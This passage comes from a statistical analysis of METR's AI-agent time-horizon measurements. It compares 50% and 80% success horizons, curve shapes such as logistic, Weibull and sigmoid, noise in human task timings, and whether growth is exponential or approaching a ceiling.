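| GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 981 | 200 days | 194 days |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 986 | 172 days | 205 days |
| o3 to Opus 4.5 | 222 | 137 days | 662 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 | 430 days | 347 days |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 109 | 101 days | about 2,000 days |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 80% horizon grew faster than the 50% horizon. Extending the period by five days to include Opus 4.5 makes the 80% horizon practically flat and more than quadruples the growth rate at 50%. When the trends start from GPT-4, the same extension changes the 80% trend from slightly faster than the 50% trend to moderately slower.

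Commenters on the 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued about this choice. One said the 80% chart showed stagnation after GPT-4, rapid improvement up to o3, and then a return to the earlier, slower rate. The post's author called this a big break in the trend because the two thresholds had previously moved together. A third participant noted that Opus 4.6 lay almost on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart.

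A rough calculation supports the commenters up to that point. On the enlarged suite, o3 has a 50% horizon of 121 minutes, and with its old slope its 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes. Taking METR's fitted values at face value, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every four months over the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, and the 80% horizon roughly every seven. Extending the period to Mythos Preview shortens the 80% doubling time to between four and a half and five months, so most of the apparent return to the slower rate depended on stopping in February. These estimates combine values from before and after the correction, so they support only a rough comparison.

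Over longer periods, the difference between the 50% and 80% trends mostly disappears. In Gulyas's refit, a METR-style logistic curve gives a doubling time of 121 days at both thresholds, even though the 18 systems include Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The isotonic fit gives 130 days at 50% and 111 days at 80%, so the 80% horizon doubles faster, contrary to the claim that its trend is weaker. METR describes the two trends as "very similar".

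A fair comparison needs the same systems, dates and task suite at both thresholds. METR's 89-day doubling time at 50% is for systems since 2024, while the paper's 204-day doubling time at 80% covers a different period, so comparing the two would suggest a large gap between the thresholds that may partly reflect the difference in dates.

### A shared slope predicts best

In its March note, METR tested whether the differences in slope between systems help to predict results. For each system and each of about 80 families of similar tasks, METR fitted the curve without that system's attempts on the family, then compared the predicted success rates with the actual ones. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so similar that a system's results on some would reveal its results on the rest.

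The note compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data, including logistic curves with separate slopes, curves with thicker tails and smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems did best on both squared error and likelihood. METR had also tried pulling each system's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions improved as the pull got stronger. Pulling the slopes all the way to the average gives a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian's tests, which used a different procedure, also favoured a shared slope.

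With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every system, so their trends are parallel by construction. For Opus 4.6, the note's figures imply horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes with a shared slope of about 0.84, a ratio of 5.2. The separate fit gives 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10. Most of the unusual gap for Opus 4.6 therefore comes from giving the system its own slope, and fitting separate slopes makes predictions worse on average.

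Moss's model in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows what parallel trends mean for forecasts. It also has no separate slope for each system. Assuming exponential growth, it predicts that the horizon for tasks of average difficulty for their length will reach one month in September 2028 at 50% success and in February 2029 at 80%. It predicts a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 at 50% and in December 2032 at 80%. The 80% date is five months later in both cases because the model can't represent a widening gap between the two trends.

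These models therefore assume that the lines are parallel, and plotting them cannot confirm it. The evidence comes from the prediction test, which shows that individual slopes are too noisy to be worth estimating from the present suite, but not that all systems have identical slopes. METR's comparison did not include a model in which the shared slope changes with release date, so a small, gradual change common to all systems could still exist. Claiming that the 80% trend is weaker would require a consistent change in β across many systems, and a single wide gap such as that of Opus 4.5 is poor evidence for one.

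### Using human reliability as the threshold

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes dropping fixed thresholds altogether. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the post argues that a system should not need 50% or 80% success at every length to count as matching them. Its alternative horizon is the longest task on which a system is more reliable than the professionals whom METR timed. This is the length at which the system's success curve crosses the human one:

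$$\ln t^{*} = \frac{\beta_a \ln h_a - \beta_m \ln h_m}{\beta_a - \beta_m}$$

Here *h*ₐ and βₐ are the system's 50% horizon and slope, and *h*ₘ and βₘ are those of the human group. The human group has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes, but a flatter curve. GPT-5 is more reliable than the human group on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

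The author argues that this growth is faster than exponential, because the denominator approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity as a system's slope approaches the human slope. The author projected that AI systems would overtake METR's human group at every task length by September 2026. A statistical comparison favoured a faster-than-exponential curve over an exponential one for this measure, but the author warned that the result was sensitive to which systems were included.

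The same property makes the measure very unstable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-reliability horizon of 440 minutes. For Opus 4.5, released five days later, the post gives 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The slopes, measured per doubling of task length, are 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the human group. With these rounded slopes, the formula gives roughly 240 billion minutes. If the Opus 4.5 slope were 0.41, the result would be about 250 million minutes, and at 0.45 it would be about 100,000. METR cannot measure one system's slope nearly that precisely.

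The author cautioned against reading much into the 444 billion figure and tried a stronger human baseline. If people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by METR's data, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes. This baseline is plausible because METR has said that the people it timed had too little incentive to finish long tasks.

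The flat curve of Opus 4.5 thus lowers its horizon at 80% success but raises it almost without limit when the model is compared with METR's human group. Both results depend on the curve's slope, and slopes were too noisy in the prediction test to estimate for each system separately. A human threshold would be useful, but it needs better data on people's success rates at long tasks, and it should not replace the fixed thresholds for judging whether growth is slowing.

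## Why the 80% horizon can lag or be understated

A method can understate the 80% horizon and still measure its growth rate correctly. If a flaw understates every system's 80% horizon by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart is lower but has the same slope, so the doubling time doesn't change. A flaw can alter the trend only if it affects later systems more or less than earlier ones.

Suppose the true 80% horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year. A method that halves every value still shows three doublings. A method that gives the right value in January and half the right value in December shows only two, so the doubling time appears to be six months. In general, if the measured horizon is *m* times the true one,

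$$\text{measured doublings} = \text{true doublings} + \log_2\frac{m_{\text{end}}}{m_{\text{start}}}$$

### Failures on very short tasks

METR's logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.85, it predicts 99.6% success on a one-minute task and 99.98% on a two-second task. Real systems occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures distort the whole curve, as METR's March note explains.

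METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which penalises each attempt by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to its outcome. A failure adds 6.9 to the penalty if the curve predicted 99.9% success, but only 2.3 if it predicted 90%. If ten of 100 attempts at very short tasks fail, the total penalty is about 69 for a curve that predicted 99.9% success and about 33 for one that predicted 90%. A flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, so it reduces the penalty.

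The flatter curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to correct that prediction. As a result, the estimated 80% horizon is too short and the estimated 50% horizon is too long.

METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This change can only improve the system's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 70 minutes to more than two hours, and the implied slope rose from 0.60 to above 0.9. No other system lost much of its 50% horizon in this test, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the limit of what the task suite can measure.

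Failures unrelated to a system's capability can also distort the trend in the 80% horizon. Suppose every system fails at least 1% of one-minute tasks, however capable it is. With a slope of 0.85, the curve predicts that a system with a ten-minute horizon will fail 12% of these tasks, so the 1% floor makes no difference. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, it predicts 0.4%, which is below the floor. The same rate of odd failures therefore flattens the curves of strong systems more than those of weak ones, making the 80% horizon appear to grow more slowly than it does.

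The slopes on the enlarged suite fit this pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives values that work out to slopes of 0.87 for Claude 4 Opus and 0.79 for GPT-5, but 0.69 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Opus 4.6. The last three are the newest of the ten leading systems listed and have the longest horizons. Between Claude 4 Opus and Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon doubles from 4.9 to 9.8, so the 80% horizon grows by one doubling less than the 50% horizon.

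That is better evidence of a lagging 80% trend than the original suite provided. But the paper gives no error margins for these slopes, and METR found that a shared slope predicts best, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. Even if the fitted curves really did flatten, failures on short tasks and a lack of long tasks could produce that result without any change in how reliability falls with task length.

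### Curves that allow for odd failures

METR tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to easy tasks. One replaces the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly and so gives failures on easy tasks a higher probability. Another keeps the logistic curve but minimises squared error, which caps each attempt's contribution to the penalty at 1. Under the reasonable alternatives, the 80% horizons of recent systems rose by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the highest estimate was about 1.5 times the lowest at the 50% threshold and about twice the lowest at 80%.

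The simplest alternative is a reliability ceiling, a maximum success rate *c* that holds even on very easy tasks. It multiplies the whole curve by *c*:

$$p = c\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

At 80% success, the logistic part must equal 0.8/*c*. Solving for the task length gives

$$h_{80} = h\left(\frac{c}{0.8} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When *c* = 1, the bracket equals one quarter and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. When *c* is below 1, success at length *h* is *c*/2, so the 50% horizon is *h*(2*c* − 1)^(1/β) instead of *h*. The table uses *h* = 8 hours and a slope of β = 0.85.

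| Ceiling *c* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 8.0 h | 94 min | 5.1 |
| 0.995 | 7.9 h | 91 min | 5.2 |
| 0.95 | 7.1 h | 67 min | 6.3 |
| 0.90 | 6.2 h | 42 min | 8.9 |
| 0.85 | 5.3 h | 18 min | 17 |
| 0.80 | 4.4 h | none | – |

A low ceiling thus reduces the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Still, both horizons are fixed multiples of *h* as long as *c* and β stay the same, so a ceiling common to all systems does not affect either doubling time. If the ceiling rose from 0.90 to 0.95 between two generations of systems, the 80% horizon would gain about 60% on top of the growth in *h*, while a falling ceiling would make it lag behind *h*.

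METR used a ceiling of 0.995, loosely based on research showing that people fail trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100 times. With the slope held fixed, this ceiling shortens the 80% horizon by about 3%. But when METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 with the ceiling, the 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to about 77. The ceiling accounts for occasional failures on easy tasks, so the rest of the curve can be steeper.

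A ceiling of about 0.89 or lower would produce a ratio as large as the one METR found for Opus 4.6, but such a ceiling is hard to reconcile with the results on very short tasks. Even o1 passed nearly all its attempts at the one-step SWAA tasks.

### The fitting error and noisy task times

METR's penalty on steep slopes, which it removed in March 2026, also flattened the curves. But the penalty shortened the 80% horizons of early systems most, which made the 80% trend look slightly too fast, so it cannot explain a lag.

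Noise in the human times is a larger concern, and Alex Barry, the statistician who wrote the March note, is least certain about its effect. He estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Noise this large puts some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, so success appears to fall less steeply with length. The longest recorded times are also probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

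The note estimates the effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). This technique adds noise to the task times, refits the curves on 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level, and records how the horizons change. It then extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. The extrapolation is fragile. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from none to an increase of 150%.

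Whether SIMEX is appropriate also depends on the kind of error. An expert might give the same eight-hour estimate to many tasks whose true lengths scatter around eight hours. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows, for a related quantity, that SIMEX in this case corrects for a bias that isn't there.

| Change to METR's method | Recent 50% horizons | 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other curves and fitting methods | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
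| Removing the penalty on steep slopes | up to 20% lower | generally higher, most of all for early systems |
| Adjusting for noise in task times | about 30% lower (0–60%) | about 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Capping task times at eight hours | 10–15% lower | little change |
| Using private tasks only | similar, except 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | lower for most recent systems |

Most of these changes bring the two horizons closer together. Adjusting for noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from 70 to 76 minutes, which reduces the ratio between them from about ten to six. The adjustment also brings the 50% estimates from three logistic fits and a Weibull fit closer together. They ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before the adjustment, and all lie between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after it.

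METR has published about 15% of the suite, and counting only the private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to about 51 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the five RE-Bench problems are all public and it did very well on them. It passed every attempt at one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

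On these estimates, noise shortens the 80% horizons of systems throughout the series, so it mostly lowers the whole 80% curve rather than changing its slope. Its effect on the 50% horizon was small until Opus 4.5. A recent lag at 80% can therefore come partly from inflated 50% values. If the newest 50% horizon should be 30% lower, the published figure is about half a doubling too high, which is two months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

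Longer tasks would better constrain the far end of the curve, but they are hard to time. In a comment on Moss's post, Barry said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update adds tasks with much longer estimated times. Estimated lengths add their own noise, and if a growing share of the tasks near the 80% horizon have estimated lengths, the bias there will grow too.

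### Failure over the course of a task

The gap between the horizons may also reflect how systems fail. Ord's first model treats a task as many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, with a constant hazard rate, or risk of failure per minute of human time. A system with an even chance of completing Monday's work then has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This exponential decay fixes the ratio between the two horizons:

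$$h_{80} = h_{50}\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,h_{50}$$

If an agent's hazard rate (its chance of failing per minute of task length) is constant, its success rate on a task three times as long as its 80% horizon is 0.8³, or 51%, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* compared this prediction with the ratio of 0.25 that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered the difference within the margin of error. The paper also points out that this model explains why METR found equal doubling times at both thresholds, since halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

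Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task. The rate falls if the shape parameter *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −(*t*/*h*₅₀)^*k*, where *h*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/*k*) times the 50% horizon. Hamilton estimated *k* at between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading systems and near 0.37 for people.

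This analysis changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every system. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Changing *k* widens or narrows the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, but a constant *k* keeps their trends parallel, just as a constant β does. Ord noted that the values of *k* clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years. Progress had come from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard rate throughout the task. A hazard rate that declines as a task goes on therefore explains why the 80% horizon is low, but not why it would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. If *k* had instead fallen from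 0.9 to 0.6 in a year when the 50% horizon grew eightfold, the 80% horizon would have grown only a little over fourfold.

The models diverge much more at higher success rates, as the next table shows. The last column gives the 99% horizon of a system whose 50% horizon is eight hours.

| Curve | *h*₅₀/*h*₈₀ | *h*₅₀/*h*₉₉ | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 3.1 | 69 | 7 min |
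| Weibull, *k* = 0.9 | 3.5 | 110 | 4 min |
| Logistic, β = 0.85 | 5.1 | 223 | 2 min |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 6.6 | 1,160 | 25 s |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37 | 21 | 93,000 | 0.3 s |

With a four-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach eight hours in about two years under constant hazard, and in almost three and a half years with a *k* of 0.6. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curves give a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curves do, though both fit the data about equally well. Logistic and Weibull curves that agree at both 50% and 80% differ less at 99%. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon on a logistic curve and about 1/400 on a Weibull curve. In either case, a 99% forecast depends largely on the choice of curve.

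Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a low *k*, like the human value, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. He was puzzled when Hamilton estimated a *k* close to that of other AI systems. Ord suggested that there might be too little data on any one system, which fits METR's evidence that individual slopes are mostly noise.

A simpler possible explanation for the Weibull result is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose a system has a constant hazard rate on every task, but with a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 80% on ten-minute tasks and 50% on 45-minute tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a *k* of 0.75, which suggests a falling hazard rate even though the rate stays constant during each task. The hard tasks account for most failures at short lengths, and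 the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. Ord's first paper had warned of this possibility in a footnote.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* tries to separate the two explanations using repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard rate is constant or falling, a system should be at least as likely to complete one task of double the length as to complete the original task twice. This did not hold for the five leading systems in the original data, for which requiring a second success reduced the success rate only as much as making the task 18% to 35% longer.

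Taken at face value, this means the hazard rate rises during a task, but it could also mean that longer tasks get harder for AI systems faster than would be expected from their human times. The result is tentative because it depends on assumptions about the spread of difficulty that can't be tested with the data. On the enlarged suite, it was not significant for any of the ten leading systems when the author used only tasks with measured human times. The paper is a preprint, and its author credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics, although he says he checked it himself.

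### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

The spread in task difficulty affects the 80% horizon differently depending on how "80% success" is defined. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives two definitions. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which its average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%.

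A hypothetical system has a one-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1.5 when the difficulty of each task is known. Half the tasks are as hard for it as typical tasks five times as long, and half are as easy as typical tasks a fifth as long. It succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks of average difficulty, but only 62% of the time across the real mix of 24-minute tasks. The marginal 80% horizon, which is measured across that mix, is nine minutes. At that length, the system passes more than 99% of the easy tasks and about 60% of the hard ones. The 50% horizon is one hour whether it is measured on tasks of average difficulty or across the mix, because the gains on easy tasks and the losses on hard ones cancel out.

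Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR was reporting something closer to the typical one. By Moss's reasoning, METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported 15 minutes, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. The best marginal horizon of any system was about six minutes. Moss found that rather short but believable, because AI systems often need several tries to get the details of a request right.

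Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits each curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, and never calculates an average difficulty. Barry agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target. He explained that a model with a separate difficulty term has to average over it afterwards, whereas METR's curve accounts for the spread in difficulty by being flatter. Moss conceded that METR's horizons were not typical, but maintained that they were not marginal either.

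The two sides disagree about both the direction and the size of the error. Kwa thought METR's published 80% horizons were too low, and that removing noise from the human times would raise them to the true marginal values. Barry's own model, which gives each task a random difficulty, produced marginal 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading systems. He suspected that Moss's were so low because Moss had treated expert estimates of task length as exact, which makes errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. Moss had warned about treating human times as known, and later said in the discussion that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions.

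Other results support METR's view of the size of the error. A fit that averages success over tasks of similar length measures the marginal rate directly, without a theory of difficulty. METR's fit of this kind puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 67 minutes before adjustment for noise, close to the 70 minutes from the logistic curve. Gulyas's isotonic fit gave 90 minutes for Opus 4.5, far above Moss's marginal values.

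Nguyen and Fithian also gave every task a random difficulty and averaged over it, as Moss recommends. For the strongest systems, the resulting success curves nearly coincide with plain logistic curves. A tenfold overstatement at 80% should have produced a visible difference between them.

The noise may still matter to users. Someone deciding whether to give a task to an AI system usually has only a rough idea of how long it would take a person. Errors in that estimate are part of the user's risk, so a horizon with all the noise removed would be too optimistic for them.

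Moss called the difference between the definitions "just a level-shift", and the forecasts support this. If growth is exponential, the marginal 80% horizon trails the typical one by 20 months, both at one month and at 125 years. So even if Moss's marginal estimates were right, the 80% trend would be no weaker. It would weaken only if success on tasks of equal length became more uneven from one generation of systems to the next.

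### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's curve has a flat stretch where tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. This could also affect the trend, because a horizon could rise quickly through that range and then slow down. It might explain why the 80% horizon on METR's original suite stalled close to 30 minutes in late 2025, but this is an inference from the curve that Nguyen and Fithian do not make.

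Going from a two-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes 3.9 doublings, or about 16 months at a four-month doubling time. If each doubling in that range needs only a quarter of the usual improvement, the whole increase takes about four months. Beyond 30 minutes, the horizon goes back to doubling every four months. The chart would show a sudden jump followed by growth at the ordinary rate, which might look like a stall. For the horizon to actually stall, difficulty would have to rise unusually steeply just above 30 minutes, but the difficulty curve is close to linear there.

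METR's published horizons are also poorly suited to showing such a jump, because its logistic curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's 50% horizons with their own estimates of each system's overall ability. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical (*R*² = 0.996), and METR's horizons matched the ability estimates more closely than the horizons from their own curve did. METR's chart thus largely smooths over the flat stretch. With a separate slope for each system, it could still affect the 80% horizon, but the effect would depend on where that system's other successes and failures lie.

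Fits that follow local changes in difficulty show the flat stretch ending earlier. In Gulyas's isotonic fit, o3 already had an 80% horizon of 51 minutes in April 2025, so the leading systems had passed 30 minutes well before the stall. A better test would use Nguyen and Fithian's curve to calculate 80% horizons for systems from 2023 to 2025 and look for a jump from about two minutes to 30. Their paper scores its predictions at the 80% level but charts horizons at 50%.

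## Fitting exponential and sigmoid trends to the horizon

The series to fit is the 50% horizon, because a ceiling on progress would show up in its growth. The procedure is to choose a scale for measuring errors, fit several curve shapes, compare them on systems left out of the fit, and then test them on later releases. The choice of scale alone can determine which shape fits best.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

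Least squares finds the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. If the errors are measured in minutes, the longest horizons dominate the sum. On METR's original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes. A curve that gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon is off by 5.4 minutes, which adds as much to the sum as a 3.3% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds adds less than a 1.5% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would.

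When misses are measured in logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts the same at every horizon length. Logs also suit least squares, which works best when all points have errors of similar size, because METR's error bars have usually extended about a factor of two each way for short and long horizons alike. In *Predictability*, a study of epidemic forecasts, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted case counts in logs because a linear scale would have given later dates too much weight.

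Fitting on a log scale has the drawback of giving the oldest systems a lot of influence. GPT-2's two-second horizon is far from every other point on the chart, so a line that has to pass near it responds slowly to a change of pace in 2024. Fitting from several start dates reveals this effect. METR did so and reported doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for three different periods.

One can also fit the trend directly to the passes and failures, without first estimating each system's horizon. A direct fit gives less weight to a system whose results leave its horizon uncertain, whereas an ordinary regression on the horizons treats every estimate as exact.

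### Comparing the shapes

An exponential has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. A logistic curve adds a ceiling, and a quadratic in the log of the horizon adds a steady change in the growth rate. The exponential is a special case of both: a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, or a quadratic with no curvature. Both curves therefore fit the data at least as well as the exponential when error is measured on the same scale, so a smaller error on the fitted systems is only weak evidence for the extra parameter.

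Held-out data give a fairer comparison, but the choice of held-out systems matters. Removing a system from the middle of the series tests interpolation between its neighbours, where all plausible curves give nearly the same values. A forecasting test fits the curves to systems released before some date, predicts the later ones, and repeats this for several dates. Even that test is weak, because there are only about 15 leading systems in almost seven years. Predicting new releases is a better test, provided the forecaster recorded the whole curve beforehand, including the ceiling.

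### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

In the logistic formula, let *K* be the ceiling, *g* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the inflection date. Differentiating and dividing by *h* gives the current growth rate, and dividing ln 2 by that rate gives the local doubling time:

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = g\left(1-\frac{h}{K}\right), \qquad \text{local doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g\,(1-h/K)}$$

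This is how long a doubling would take if growth continued at its current rate. Early on, the sigmoid nearly matches the exponential *K*e^(*g*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing *h* by this exponential gives 1 − *h*/*K*, so a horizon at a tenth of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential.

| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Local doubling time (4 months at the start) | Shortfall from the exponential |
|---|---|---|
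| 1% | 4.04 months | 1% |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 10% |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 25% |
| 50% | 8 months | 50% |
| 75% | 16 months | 75% |
| 90% | 40 months | 90% |

A sigmoid can fall up to 50% below the exponential and stay within an error bar of a factor of two, so a single horizon can't distinguish the two shapes until the sigmoid reaches its inflection point. Some error bars are wider, such as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, which extends to a factor of 2.7 below the estimate and 4.2 above it.

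Fitting several systems together gives a more precise growth rate, but not precise enough to detect a small slowdown. Suppose six leading systems are released at even intervals over a year, and each lies about a third above or below the trend. The estimated growth rate then has a standard error of about 0.03 per month, compared with a rate of 0.173 for a four-month doubling time. Such data are compatible with doubling times from 3.4 to 4.8 months, so a slowdown from 4.0 to 4.4 months would go unnoticed. The sigmoid would rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half in less than 13 months.

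Rearranging the formula gives a lower limit on the ceiling. If growth is at most 20% slower than it was at the start, the horizon is at most a fifth of the ceiling, so a 12-hour horizon implies a ceiling of at least 60 hours. This only works if *g* has stayed constant. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024, so it is unclear which early rate to compare with.

### Forecasts of ceilings in other fields

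Epidemiologists had the same problem in the spring of 2020. Castro and colleagues modelled Spain's COVID-19 outbreak with equations that let people enter and leave lockdown. They fitted the model to the number of active cases up to 29 March, when the curve was already bending. The fit gave a 26% probability that the lockdown would stop the growth and a 74% probability that it would only slow it. The 95% range ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show whether the original lockdown would have stopped the growth.

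Better data would not have solved the problem. Fitting the model to simulated cases with no noise still left a wide range of futures possible, and adding more days of data did not always narrow that range.

Their model also produces a bend whether or not the epidemic is under control, because growth may be changing from one exponential to a slower one. A logistic curve cannot represent that change, so fitting one to any bend implies a ceiling. If the horizon's doubling time went from four months to eight and stayed there, a logistic reading would place the horizon at half of a ceiling that didn't exist. The analogy is limited because nothing acts on AI development the way lockdowns act on an epidemic, and because the forecasts were most sensitive near the threshold between slowing the epidemic and stopping it.

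*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports a study, conducted with Alain Debecker, of about 35,000 S-curve fits to simulated data. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. The error in horizon measurements is well above 10%, and whether they cover half the curve depends on the ceiling, which the fit is supposed to estimate.

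Logistic fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis (2007) reports this bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* and says noisy data make it worse. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on energy technologies, found the same bias in standard methods and reports that it can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. A logistic fit to early data may therefore place the ceiling just above the latest points even if the true ceiling is much higher.

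The thesis also compares 120 historical technologies and finds that their growth curves are systematically asymmetric. The inflection point lies at half the ceiling on a logistic curve, but at 37% of the ceiling on a Gompertz curve, a common asymmetric alternative.

### METR's case for the exponential

METR compared three curves for the horizons of systems released between early 2019 and March 2025: a straight line in minutes, a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, and an exponential. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR reported an *R*² of 0.98 for the regression of log horizon on release date, so the fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation in log horizon between systems.

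METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit. Its objection must be that the ceiling is unstable, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling matches any exponential and so cannot have larger errors. When METR first made the comparison, it had only 11 leading systems and thought extra parameters would be more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast.

This is a good argument against trusting any particular ceiling, and the work on epidemics and S-curves supports it. But neither the argument nor the high *R*² gives a reason to think that a ceiling is absent or distant. The horizons span about 12 doublings, so an *R*² of 0.98 still allows typical errors of about a third. A sigmoid whose latest point lay at a quarter of its ceiling could fit about as well as an exponential.

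### The sigmoid of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They fit a sigmoid by minimising squared error in minutes over 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. They read METR as claiming that a sigmoid's inflection point lies far in the future, but METR argues that the data are insufficient to locate it.

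The paper scores this curve against four others. Three come from a second model, described below, which multiplies a "base" component by a "reasoning" component.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error, in squared minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | Likelihood of passes and failures | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logs | 340 |
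| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | Likelihood of passes and failures | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | Likelihood of passes and failures | 2,875 |

They warn that the comparison is unfair because the fits optimised different losses, and that all the errors were measured on the systems used for fitting. Their models also have more parameters than METR's line.

The first caveat explains most of the sigmoid's advantage over METR's exponential, which was not meant to minimise errors in minutes. Roughly refitting an exponential to the same 15 horizons by minimising squared error in minutes lowers the error from 340 to about 95. The remaining gap comes from the sigmoid's third parameter and the slow growth between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last two systems in the set.

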